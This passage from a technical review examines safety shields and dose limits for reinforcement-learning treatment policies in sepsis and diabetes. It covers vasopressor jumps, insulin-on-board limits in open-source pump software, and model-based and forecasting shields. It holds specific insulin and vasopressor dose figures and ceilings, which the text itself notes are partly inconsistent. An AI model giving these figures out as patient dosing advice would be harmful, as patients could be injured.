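Norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so a change in dose takes effect quickly. A sudden increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure collapse. Clinicians therefore adjust the dose gradually. A policy that doesn't use earlier states, such as the AI Clinician, may therefore recommend a dose far from the last one.

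In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020), Jia, Burden and colleagues trained a neural network policy on hospital records. They used a grid of 25 actions, which *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) still used. Their five vasopressor levels had median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms/kg/min. They then counted the patients for whom the dose went from zero to the top level, or from the top level to zero, in a single step.

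| | Clinicians | Learned policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one maximum jump, out of 2,160 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of decisions that included a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy differed in two ways. The researchers added the change from the previous vasopressor dose to the state, and they added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

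$$\lambda\,\max\big(|\Delta v|-0.75,\;0\big)$$

Here Δv is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows beyond that. The two modifications cut the number of patients with a maximum jump by 77.5%, though the remaining share was three times the clinicians' share. The estimated value also fell, but some of that drop may only correct an overestimate, since value estimates for rarely used doses tend to be too high.

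The added information about the last dose may have mattered more than the penalty. As printed, the penalty depends only on which dose scores highest. A small adjustment to the network usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the penalty would have little effect on ordinary training. Jia and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

The threshold also misses jumps from the second dose level to the top one. That change is 0.786 − 0.04 = 0.746, just under 0.75, so it is not penalized, although it is clinically almost the same as a jump from the lowest level to the top. The count of maximum jumps leaves it out too. The researchers report that the modified policy's doses were smoother overall, but the drop from 35% to 7.9% could include some patients whose jump started from 0.04 instead.

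Fang and colleagues found a similar problem with a policy that chose exact doses. They report that dose changes of more than 0.75 occurred at a rate of 2.45% for physicians and 21% for the policy. The 21% can't be a share of decisions, although the table implies that it is. Every such change starts or ends at a dose above 0.75, and only 7.44% of the policy's doses were that high. Each dose is part of at most two changes, so these changes could make up at most about 15% of decisions. The 21% may be a share of patients, which is how Jia and colleagues counted.

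A shield could forbid large changes in dose outright, but its designer would have to specify the time allowed for a change. The records group treatment into four-hour windows, so for some of the 57 patients whose dose jumped under clinicians' care, a nurse may have raised it in small steps over those hours. If a doctor rejected the last recommendation, the shield should compare the new one with the dose the patient actually received. The limit also has to cover decreases, so a shield that replaces a high vasopressor dose with zero could itself violate the limit.

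### Leaving actions out

A policy cannot recommend a dose outside its action set, however high the dose's estimated value. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) limits doses this way. Its policies choose a norepinephrine dose, from just above zero to 0.5 micrograms/kg/min, and whether to give a second vasopressor, vasopressin. In one version, the norepinephrine dose can be any number in that range. In another, the policy chooses one of 3, 5 or 10 equal blocks of the range and recommends the midpoint of that block, so with ten blocks the possible doses run from 0.025 to 0.475.

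A third version limits the change of dose. The policy raises or lowers the current dose by a multiple of 0.05, up to a maximum step of 0.1 or 0.2, or leaves it unchanged. The current dose is part of the state, and the software removes any step that would take the dose outside the allowed range. This guarantees gradual changes, but it can be slow. With a maximum step of 0.1, going from 0.05 to 0.5 takes five decisions. If decisions came every four hours, as they do for the AI Clinician, the patient would reach the full dose 16 hours after the first increase.

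The dose range excludes zero because the patients were already receiving norepinephrine, and Zou and colleagues treat it as the drug that should always be running. The policy can therefore reduce the dose but can never recommend stopping the drug, so a clinician has to make that decision.

Limits on one drug don't restrain the use of another. Two of these policies stayed within every norepinephrine limit and had the same settings except for the maximum norepinephrine step. The policy with a maximum step of 0.2 recommended vasopressin in 97.3% of decisions, and the one with a maximum step of 0.1 recommended it in 34.6%. Clinicians had used it in 38.8%.

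Researchers who restrict the action set must also decide how to handle recorded doses outside it. Zou and colleagues clipped them, so a patient who received 0.8 appears in the training data as having received 0.5. The policy then learns about 0.5 partly from patients who were given more and were probably sicker. Frost and Harris (2026) instead removed large changes in *Insulin4RL*, a dataset of 376,310 insulin decisions for intensive care patients. They excluded changes of more than 5.5 units/hour from the decisions that a policy learns from. This avoids mislabeling doses, but it leaves out situations in which a clinician thought a large change was necessary.

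The policies that Frost and Harris trained can leave the insulin rate unchanged, change it by 0.5 to 5 units/hour, or stop the infusion. This limit applies to each decision, and the policy makes a decision whenever someone measures the patient's glucose. The rate could therefore rise twice as fast in a patient measured every half hour as in one measured hourly. The action set also allows several increases of 5 units/hour in a row, which is a reason to combine a limit on change with an absolute maximum.

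*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) found that sorting ventilator settings into bins can introduce distribution shift, because the software has to turn each bin back into an exact setting, which may differ from the ones clinicians used. Leaving actions out works best when the choices are naturally separate, as when a prescribing system can choose only from a short list of drugs.

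### Insulin still at work

The simulated diabetes policy in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the software multiplies by the patient's maximum bolus (a dose given all at once). The software also requires 60 minutes between boluses. But rapid-acting insulin works for about five hours, so several permitted doses can overlap. Preventing this requires a limit on insulin on board, which is the insulin still active from earlier doses.

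No sensor measures insulin on board. A program estimates it from the doses delivered and an assumed rate at which insulin is absorbed and used up. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, use a model in which insulin passes through two compartments, first the tissue under the skin and then the blood. If a patient receives a single dose D, the model gives the amount remaining after t minutes as

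$$B(t)=D\,(1+Kt)\,e^{-Kt}$$

where K is the speed at which the insulin moves through the body. For a typical patient in their study, K is about 1/50 per minute. After a 6-unit dose, about 4.0 units remain after one hour, 1.9 after two hours and 0.3 after four. If the patient instead receives 4 units every hour, the total just after the third dose is 4 + 2.7 + 1.2 = 7.9 units. A maximum of 5 units per dose would allow every one of these doses, whereas a limit of 6 units on board would cut or block the second and third.

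The estimate depends heavily on K. Two hours after the 6-unit dose, it is 1.1 units if K is 30% higher and 3.0 units if K is 30% lower. Insulin absorption can vary by 10–30% within one person and by 20–50% between people, according to Villa-Tamayo and colleagues. If K is set too high, the program underestimates how much insulin is left and may give more when the patient already has enough.

### Limits in open-source insulin software

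The clearest examples of these limits in everyday use come from open-source programs that read a glucose sensor and adjust an insulin pump. OpenAPS is an early one, and AndroidAPS (now called AAPS) and iAPS use versions of its dosing algorithm. Most of the dosing rules are hand-designed, but a feature called Autosens estimates the user's current insulin sensitivity from recent glucose readings, and the software limits how far that estimate can change the dosing. The other limits apply however a dose was calculated, so they are a good model for a shield around a learned policy.

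A pump delivers insulin in two ways, as boluses and as a slow background flow called the basal rate. The user has a schedule of basal rates for the day, and the program can temporarily raise or lower the rate. Two multipliers limit how far it can go up. The first, with a default of 3, applies to the highest rate in the day's schedule, and the second, with a default of 4, applies to the rate scheduled for the present time:

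$$\text{highest temporary rate}=\min\big(3\times b_{\text{peak}},\;4\times b_{\text{now}}\big)$$

iAPS's *OpenAPS Main Settings* has an example with a user called Bill, whose schedule peaks at 2 units/hour in the evening and is 1 unit/hour in the morning. In the morning, the first multiplier gives 3 × 2 = 6 units/hour and the second gives 4 × 1 = 4, so the program can deliver at most 4. The page is a little confusing on this point, because it calculates 6 as Bill's maximum at 7 a.m. and 4 as the maximum at 9 a.m., although the scheduled rate is the same at both times. The documentation of AAPS settles the matter by stating that the program may never exceed either limit, which means the lower one applies. At Bill's evening peak, the limits are 6 and 8, so the first multiplier becomes the stricter one.

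The max IOB setting (max_iob in OpenAPS's code) limits accumulated insulin. These programs count insulin on board (IOB) relative to the scheduled basal rate, so it can be negative after a period of reduced delivery. When insulin on board is above max IOB, the program stops adding insulin until the level falls. The default in iAPS is zero, which lets the program lower the basal rate but not raise it above the schedule. The documentation suggests gradually raising the setting toward the user's average mealtime bolus plus three times the highest scheduled basal rate. For Bill, whose average bolus is 6 units, this gives 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 units. The limit doesn't apply to boluses that Bill gives by hand.

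The programs can also correct high glucose with small automatic boluses. AAPS limits each one to the smallest of three amounts: the basal insulin for a set period (30 minutes by default), half the insulin the program calculates is needed, and the amount that would bring insulin on board up to max IOB. In the morning, 30 minutes of Bill's basal insulin is 0.5 units. If the program calculated a need for 2 units and Bill had 11.8 units on board, the three amounts would be 0.5, 1 and 0.2 units, so it would deliver 0.2. Without the other two limits, boluses of 0.5 units every five minutes would total 6 units in an hour, more than the 4 units that the basal limits allow.

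Users can adjust these settings, but only below ceilings written into the program. AAPS has different ceilings for different types of patient:

| Patient type | Largest bolus (units) | Highest basal rate (units/hour) | Highest max IOB setting (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Teenager | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Adult | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| Insulin-resistant adult | 25 | 12 | 30 |
| Pregnant | 60 | 25 | 70 |

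The last column applies when the small automatic boluses are turned on. Elsewhere on the same page, AAPS gives lower ceilings of 3, 7, 12, 25 and 40 units for the same setting. Anyone copying these limits into another system would need to check them against the AAPS code.

When the algorithm's recommended basal rate exceeds the user's maximum, the program delivers the maximum instead, according to iAPS's *Pump Settings*. When the user enters a rate above the maximum, the program ignores it and continues the current rate. It does not alert the user about the limit, so a user whose maximum is too low could have unexplained high glucose for weeks.

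### A limit that varies with the patient

The right amount of insulin on board changes during the day because the body's response to insulin changes. Villa-Tamayo and colleagues built a safety layer that adjusts the limit on insulin on board accordingly. When necessary, the layer reduces the doses set by a conventional controller, which uses equations for glucose and insulin.

The layer first calculates how much insulin the patient would have on board with standard treatment, meaning the usual basal rate plus a bolus for each meal. It does so for all values of K within 30% of the patient's usual value, which produces a band of curves. It then uses the lower edge of the band as the current limit if glucose or the patient's recent responses suggest a risk of low glucose, the upper edge if they suggest that the patient needs more insulin than usual, and the middle curve in unclear cases.

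The layer scales doses instead of blocking them. It estimates insulin on board at several moments within each five-minute interval and multiplies the controller's dose by the fraction of those estimates that are within the limit. If two of five are within it, the patient gets 40% of the dose.

The researchers ran ten 36-hour simulations for each of ten virtual adults, with sensor noise and daily changes in how the body handled glucose. Some of the percentages are means and others are medians, so the rows don't add up to exactly 100.

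| Limit on insulin on board | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 13.7% | 2.4% |
| Always the middle curve | 61.9% | 5.8% | 32.5% |
| Chosen from the band | 92.7% | 0% | 6.3% |

Always using the middle curve reduced low glucose but left patients with high glucose almost a third of the time. The limit was too strict when they needed more insulin and still too loose when they needed less. Varying the limit largely corrected both problems.

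The band represents uncertainty about how quickly insulin is absorbed, but the researchers instead varied insulin sensitivity, the liver's regulation of glucose and the body's own glucose production in the simulation. The results are therefore good evidence for varying the limit, but they don't show that the band is the right width. The layer also removes the limit when glucose is between 140 and 180 and rising ever faster while the patient's need for insulin seems to be increasing. The limit is therefore not truly hard, and a faulty sensor that showed glucose rising could help remove it. A fixed ceiling above the variable limit would guard against that.

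### One number for many patients

Any single limit for a group of patients will be too low for some and too high for others. The AAPS ceiling of 22 units for adults is too high for some. An adult with an average bolus of 3 units and a peak basal rate of 0.5 units/hour would have a recommended max IOB of 3 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 units, about a fifth of the ceiling. For this person, the ceiling would block an absurd setting but still allow a dangerous one. Lowering it to 4.5 units for all adults would leave Bill, who needs 12, with high glucose after many meals.

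A vasopressor ceiling of 0.5 micrograms/kg/min likewise gives no protection to a patient who is harmed by 0.3, and it could deny treatment to one who needs 0.8. Fang and colleagues point out that the correct maximum may be zero for someone who cannot tolerate the drug. Dividing patients into types helps, but large differences remain within each type, and someone has to assign each patient to the right type.

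Insulin software addresses this by setting a personal limit below the common ceiling. The user, who often has years of experience with their own doses, starts with a low setting and raises it over weeks while watching the results. A patient who arrived in intensive care with septic shock an hour ago has no such history, and there is no time to start low and wait.

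## Computing safe actions from a model of the patient

A fixed dose limit stays the same whether the patient's glucose or blood pressure is rising or falling. A shield with a model of the patient can calculate the effects of each dose and block any dose that would make later harm unavoidable, even when every current measurement is normal.

### Doses that cannot be taken back

In a simplified example, a patient has a glucose of 160 mg/dL, each unit of insulin eventually lowers it by 40 mg/dL, and nothing else affects it. The patient has just received 2.6 units, so glucose will eventually fall by 104, to 56, well below the usual limit of 70. But if the insulin acts at the typical speed given in the previous section, glucose will still be 88 after two hours and will drop below 70 only after about three. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already given, so nothing it does later, including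 stopping delivery, will prevent the low.

The *safe set* is the set of states from which some treatment still avoids failure. For this pump, a state with glucose G and B units on board is in the safe set if G − 40B is at least 70. A shield should therefore allow a dose a only if

$$G-40\,(B+a)\ \ge\ 70$$

This allows a total of 2.25 units of insulin on board at a glucose of 160, but only 1 unit at 110, so the limit rises and falls with the patient's glucose.

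The safe set also depends on which treatments are available. A dose of 2.6 units of insulin may be acceptable if the patient can eat sugar when glucose drops, but a sleeping patient may not respond to an alarm. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so a nurse can usually correct an excessive dose, but a policy that decides every four hours cannot do so in time. Fluid is more like insulin because clinicians cannot remove it quickly.

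### Finding the safe set with a game

Real systems rarely have a safe set that fits in one line of algebra. Alshiekh and colleagues compute it automatically, and illustrate the method with a 100-liter hot water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve. The designer supplies two things:

- **A rule.** The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, to limit wear.
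- **An abstract model.** An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and users draw off 0 to 1 liter per second. The model contains no probabilities, only a list of what could happen.

The software combines the rule and the model into a game between two players, the controller and the environment. The controller chooses whether the valve is open or closed. The environment chooses how much water flows in and out, within the model's ranges, and wins if the rule is ever broken. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the calculation cover the worst case. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

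To solve the game, the software starts with W₀, all the states in which the rule still holds, and repeatedly removes states from which the controller might be forced out:

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_k\,\}$$

When a round removes no states, the remaining set W is the safe set. In each state, the shield permits exactly the actions whose possible next states are all in W.

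For the tank, the shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 liters. A level of 94 is safe in itself, but opening the valve then commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 liters and bring the tank to 100. An insulin dose is the same kind of commitment, but it lasts about five hours.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never lets the rule be broken, and that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Both results depend on the model being *conservative*, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do. In the game, any event outside the model counts as a win for the controller. If the real inflow reached 3 liters per second, the tank could overflow without contradicting the proof. The proof likewise would not cover a patient whose sensitivity to insulin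 rose beyond the modeled range.

### Allowing a small risk

Almost any dose of insulin has some chance of causing low glucose, so a shield that allowed only doses with no such risk would block nearly all of them. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* gives an example from a small navigation task, where a strict shield allowed only 2% of the actions chosen by an agent that ignored safety.

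A *probabilistic shield* accepts a limited risk instead. The version in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows the actions

$$\{\,a:\ P_h(s,a)\ \ge\ 1-\theta\,\}$$

where P_h(s, a) is the probability of getting through the next h steps without failure after taking action a, if every later action is the safest one available. With θ at 0.05, the paper's default, the shield blocks an action whose risk is above 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest. For a patient in septic shock, this exception could easily become the normal case, since death may be more than 5% likely under any treatment.

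The calculation assumes the safest treatment after the present step, but the policy will probably not choose it. It also ignores risk already taken, so a policy can take the full allowed risk again at every decision. In one test from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, a device had to serve requests before its battery ran out. A shield that limited only the extra risk of each action allowed every action, and the total risk of failure was 47.9%, against a target of 1%.

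How many steps ahead a shield looks also affects safety. In a simulated task where an agent moved around a gravity well, the final policy failed in 47.1% of episodes with a shield that looked 6 steps ahead. With a shield that looked 200 steps ahead, it failed in 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. In another task, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead let it take the riskier road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in failure. No episodes failed with shields that looked at least 100 steps ahead.

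*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that for any limit on total risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some policy that meets it. Suppose that a patient's glucose is equally likely to rise or stay level overnight, that a large dose carries a 10% risk of harm in either case, and that the limit is 5%. A policy that gives the large dose in only one of the two cases meets the limit, because its total risk is 0.5 × 10% = 5%. A policy that gives it in both cases has a total risk of 10% and exceeds the limit. The shield observes only the case that occurs, not what the policy would have done in the other. If it allows the large dose in both cases, it lets through the policy that exceeds the limit. If it forbids the dose in either case, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

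Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by having the policy specify in advance how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. In the example, it could assign 10% to the night when glucose rises and nothing to the other night. Their shield then checks that the average of the assigned risks stays within the budget. An ordinary dosing policy outputs only a dose, so its designers would have to add the division of risk as a second output.

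### The model that medicine lacks

All these guarantees require a model of what each action can do. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that existing shields typically assume that the transition probabilities are known, and that this is seldom realistic. An engineer can measure the largest flow through a valve, but nobody can say with similar confidence how far a given patient's blood pressure could fall in the four hours after a dose.

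Widening the model until it covers every patient makes the shield so restrictive that it is nearly useless. In the earlier example, one unit of insulin lowered glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the shield had to cover patients whose glucose falls by 20 to 100 mg/dL per unit, it could allow only 0.9 units on board at a glucose of 160 mg/dL. That limit protects the most sensitive patient, but the least sensitive one could safely have 4.5 units.

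Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose learning a set of possible models from sampled transitions and keeping the risk below the limit under the worst model in the set. With few samples, the set is large and the shield is strict, and the set shrinks as samples accumulate. This works when a researcher can sample each action as often as needed. Hospital records contain few samples of unusual doses, and they only partly show why clinicians chose those doses. The missing reasons also complicate shields that researchers estimate from records.

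*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that starts with less information. It is given the possible transitions and learns their probabilities while the agent acts. An overcautious early shield could prevent all learning, so the agent takes a completely random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would forbid it, which no hospital could allow with patients.

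Another problem is that the patient's true state is partly hidden. For example, a shield may be unable to determine how much insulin is still under the skin, even if its model of insulin is correct.

Diabetes is the most promising condition for trying model-based shields, because its simulators are good and a glucose sensor gives a new reading every few minutes.

### Policies that were safe for one patient

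*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested whether a policy that keeps its training patient safe also keeps other people safe, and whether a forecasting shield helps when it does not. The researchers, Minjae Kwon, Josephine Lamp and Lu Feng, built a simulator with 30 virtual people (10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults). They simulated three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the policy could recommend a bolus of insulin, some food, both or neither. Background insulin was fixed.

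The researchers trained policies with eight algorithms that limit the average penalty for unsafe glucose. For each condition and age group, they trained each algorithm on only one patient and tested the resulting policy on the other nine for seven simulated days. They used a single training patient to reflect how scarce individual data can be. They repeated the experiment from three random starting points.

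For seven of the eight algorithms, time in range was 83–89% on the training patients and 74–78% on the new ones. The average drop was 10.4 percentage points, or about two and a half more hours a day outside the target range. The researchers had set goals of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5. The risk index is an average danger score that gives extra weight to low glucose. All seven algorithms met both goals on the training patients and missed both on the new ones.

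The eighth algorithm, PCPO, reached only 37% on its training patients. It had not learned to control glucose, so its 2-point improvement on new patients does not show how well it generalizes.

This is a clear case of distribution shift. The training constraint limits average cost for a body that responds to insulin in a particular way, and the same dose can be too much for a more sensitive person. The drop would probably be smaller for a policy trained on hundreds of patients, but the study did not test how quickly the gap shrinks as training patients are added.

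### A shield that forecasts each dose

The researchers' shield uses a forecasting model that has learned a set of basic glucose curves. Given a patient's recent glucose, insulin and meals, each curve describes one way that glucose might change over the next two hours. The model then finds the mixture of curves that best fits that patient's recent history:

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\ \lVert Gw-y\rVert^{2}+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^{2}$$

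Each column of G contains the changes predicted by one curve, y contains the actual changes, and w contains the weights. The last term keeps the weights from becoming extreme. To make a forecast, the model adds the weighted changes to the latest glucose value. Adapting the model to a new patient therefore requires solving for a few weights but no retraining.

What the shield does next depends on current glucose:

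| Current glucose (mg/dL) | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Promotes a rescue snack of about 15 g of carbohydrate and penalizes all boluses |
| 60 to just under 80 | Makes no forecast checks |
| 80 or above | Forecasts the effect of the policy's preferred actions and penalizes the risky ones |

When glucose is 80 or above, the shield takes the policy's few highest-rated boluses and pairs each one with every possible amount of food. It forecasts two hours of glucose for each pair and records the lowest and highest values. It penalizes the pair if the lowest is below 80 or the highest is above a limit set somewhat under 180. The clinical limit for low glucose is 70, so the threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 for forecast errors.

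The penalty makes an action less likely but still possible. The study's appendix adds a fixed rule that penalizes all but the two lowest bolus levels when glucose is between 70 and 180. The reported results don't separate the effect of this rule from that of the forecasts, so some of the benefit may come from the rule.

### Gains, and the cases without any

The table gives the change in time in range, in percentage points, when the researchers added the forecasting shield for the unseen patients.

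| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Average | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.4 |

The gains of 13–14% for strong algorithms in the paper's abstract are the results for CPO and PPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes with a pump. The average over all 24 combinations is about 5.6 points, or roughly 80 minutes a day. That is still useful, but it recovers only about half of what the policies had lost on new patients. The paper also reports an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, which is close to the average for the six algorithms that improved but higher than the average for all eight.

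Some individual results are uncertain. In type 2 diabetes with a pump, RCPO's time in range with the shield had a standard deviation of more than 10 points between random starting points. CRPO's gain of 11.8, the largest without a pump, has a reported variation of exactly zero. That would be strange for three runs of a noisy simulation and may mean that only one run counted.

For patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose more variable under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. The researchers suggest that rescue snacks were responsible, because the snacks raise glucose suddenly. They consider the added variability acceptable when it comes from preventing a severe low.

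The shield did little to improve PCPO, whose time in range stayed below 46% in every condition. The shield adjusts the probabilities that the policy assigns to doses, so it can't help much if all the likely doses are bad. This hardly depends on the patient's condition, and fixing it requires a better policy.

In a further test, patients followed only some of the recommendations. When they followed half, the shield still raised average time in range for every algorithm, but the gain for CRPO fell from 9.2 points with full compliance to 2.9.

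The shield's checks triggered at 28–34% of decisions for every algorithm except PCPO. A shield that intervenes this often is a large part of the treatment, so its errors matter as much as the policy's. The shield also made the simulations 33 to 41 times slower, though this is probably manageable when decisions are five minutes apart.

### Why the fixed rules caused swings

For comparison, the researchers tested a shield with fixed rules, modeled on the safety features of commercial pumps. When glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the shield forced the patient to eat and blocked insulin. It also blocked boluses when glucose was below 100 and falling. Above 250, it forced a bolus unless the patient already had 2 units of insulin on board.

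This often made control worse. Time in range fell in 18 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and condition, and the risk index rose in 23. A forced bolus could overshoot and cause low glucose, which triggered a forced snack that raised glucose again. Results for two algorithms in type 1 diabetes, taken from the study's appendix, show the trade-off. The appendix averages differ slightly from those behind the gains above.

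| Policy and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, forecasts | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

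In type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules prevented low glucose better than the forecasting shield did for all eight algorithms. Someone who has had a seizure from low glucose might reasonably prefer the rules. The forecasting shield gave better control overall, but high-glucose events rose slightly for PPO-Lag and three other algorithms.

The result is weak evidence against fixed limits in general. The tested rule could force insulin on a patient, which is much riskier than only reducing or blocking a dose, as most of the limits in the previous sections do. The threshold of 2 units of insulin on board was also the same for everyone, although the virtual patients' weights ranged from 24 to 111 kg. A version with personal limits and no forced boluses might have done considerably better.

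### Gaps in the checks

The shield makes no forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, where a mistaken bolus would do the most immediate harm. The researchers turned forecasting off in this range because small errors near the limit made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending rescue snacks. The simulator partly covers the gap by rejecting every bolus when glucose is below 70, with or without the shield. Between 70 and 80, only the cap on larger boluses could offer protection, and even that may be off, since the main text describes the whole shield as disabled there. On a real pump without the simulator's rule, the shield would provide no reliable check on insulin at a glucose of 65.

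Blocking all boluses when glucose is below 80 would close the gap without forecasting. But it would cause false blocks, since a person with a glucose of 75 who is about to eat a large meal may well need insulin.

The finite penalty is another weakness. Suppose that the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 0.9 and a safe alternative 0.1. The shield subtracts 2 from the logarithm of the dangerous dose's probability, then rescales both probabilities so that they add up to 1:

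$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-2}}{0.9\,e^{-2}+0.1}\approx 0.55$$

The system would still choose the dangerous dose 55% of the time. The study's main experiments used larger penalties of 5, 10 or 15, but these can also fail if the policy strongly favors the dangerous dose. If the policy initially gives that dose a 99.9% probability, a penalty of 5 lowers it only to 87%.

The penalty can also push the system toward doses that the shield has not checked, because the shield forecasts the effects of only the policy's preferred boluses and the others receive no forecast penalty. Suppose that the checked actions have a combined probability of 97% and all of them fail. A penalty of 5 then raises the combined probability of the unchecked actions from 3% to 82%. As the rule is written, every checked action fails whenever glucose is well above 180, because no bolus can bring the next reading under the upper limit.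 Unless the software handles this case separately, the shield then favors boluses to which the policy gave low probability, and the cap on larger boluses no longer applies.

### What the guarantee covers

The paper proves that if a forecast is *reliable*, any action the forecasting shield permits avoids low glucose with probability at least 1 − α. A forecast is reliable if, with probability at least 1 − α, predicted glucose is never more than ε above actual glucose during the forecast window, where ε is the safety margin of 10. The shield permits an action only when predicted glucose stays at or above 80, so if the forecast is at most 10 too high, actual glucose stays at or above 70.

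The proof is correct, but the researchers never measured α. They set the margin at about twice the forecast's typical error, which was 4.4 mg/dL on simulated days held back from training. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error was about 8 for adults with type 2 diabetes and 30 for children with type 1. With an average error of 30, a margin of 10 can't be enough most of the time. Fitting the weights to each patient instead of using average weights reduced these errors by only 1–10%. Like the policy, the forecasting model is learned from data, so distribution shift can affect it too.

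Even a measured reliability of 95% could be misleading. The theorem requires that reliability for each action, whereas a test would normally report an average over many decisions. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed doses would cause low glucose, so 98% would be harmless even without a shield. Suppose also that the forecast is wrong by more than the margin for 50 of the 1,000. Those 50 could include all 20 dangerous doses, and the shield could then let every one through even though the forecast was 95% reliable.

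A shield lets a dangerous dose through when the forecast is too optimistic, and forecasts are likely to be worst for unusual patients and doses. The researchers acknowledge that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could invalidate the forecasts. A more useful test would measure how many of the truly dangerous doses the shield caught for each type of patient.

The theorem also doesn't cover what happens after the two-hour window. The patient at the start of this section, with a glucose of 160 and 2.6 units of insulin on board, would have a glucose of 88 after two hours. A shield with a perfect two-hour forecast would approve that dose, although glucose would later fall to 56. The shield therefore checks whether the patient stays safe for two hours, but not whether the patient is still in the safe set at the end. In the simulator, the policy can usually correct the problem by recommending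 food, and the simulated patients in the main experiments always followed accepted recommendations.

Finally, a small risk per window adds up. A day contains 12 two-hour windows. If each one independently carries a 5% risk of low glucose, the risk over the day is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46$$

and over a week it is almost 99%. To keep the daily risk at 5%, the risk per window would have to be about 0.4%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model fits most people well and a few people badly, fewer patients will have a low on any given day, but the same few will have them repeatedly.

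## Limits inferred from past treatment

The shields in the previous section need a model of how patients respond to treatment, which medicine mostly lacks. But hospitals have records of what clinicians did and what happened next, and researchers have used them to derive limits instead of writing them by hand. A program can allow only the treatments that clinicians gave often enough to similar patients, draw a boundary around the recorded combinations of patient and treatment, or estimate which treatments lead to a state where death is almost certain.

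### Treatments that clinicians gave often enough

The simplest limit needs only counts. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, use one in a simulated environment for comparing learning algorithms, which they built from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients. They closely followed the AI Clinician's design, with similar patient groups and the same grid of 25 treatments. In each state s, the limit allows the treatments

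$$\mathcal{A}(s)=\{\,a:\ C(s,a)>\tau\,\}$$

where C(s, a) is the number of times clinicians gave treatment a in state s, and τ is the threshold. Suppose that the records contain 300 decisions for one state:

| Treatment | Times given | τ = 5 | τ = 20 | τ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor, low fluid | 150 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No vasopressor, medium fluid | 70 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
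| Low vasopressor, low fluid | 40 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Low vasopressor, medium fluid | 22 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Medium vasopressor, medium fluid | 12 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| High vasopressor, medium fluid | 5 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| High vasopressor, no fluid | 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The other 18 treatments never occur in this state, so every threshold forbids them.

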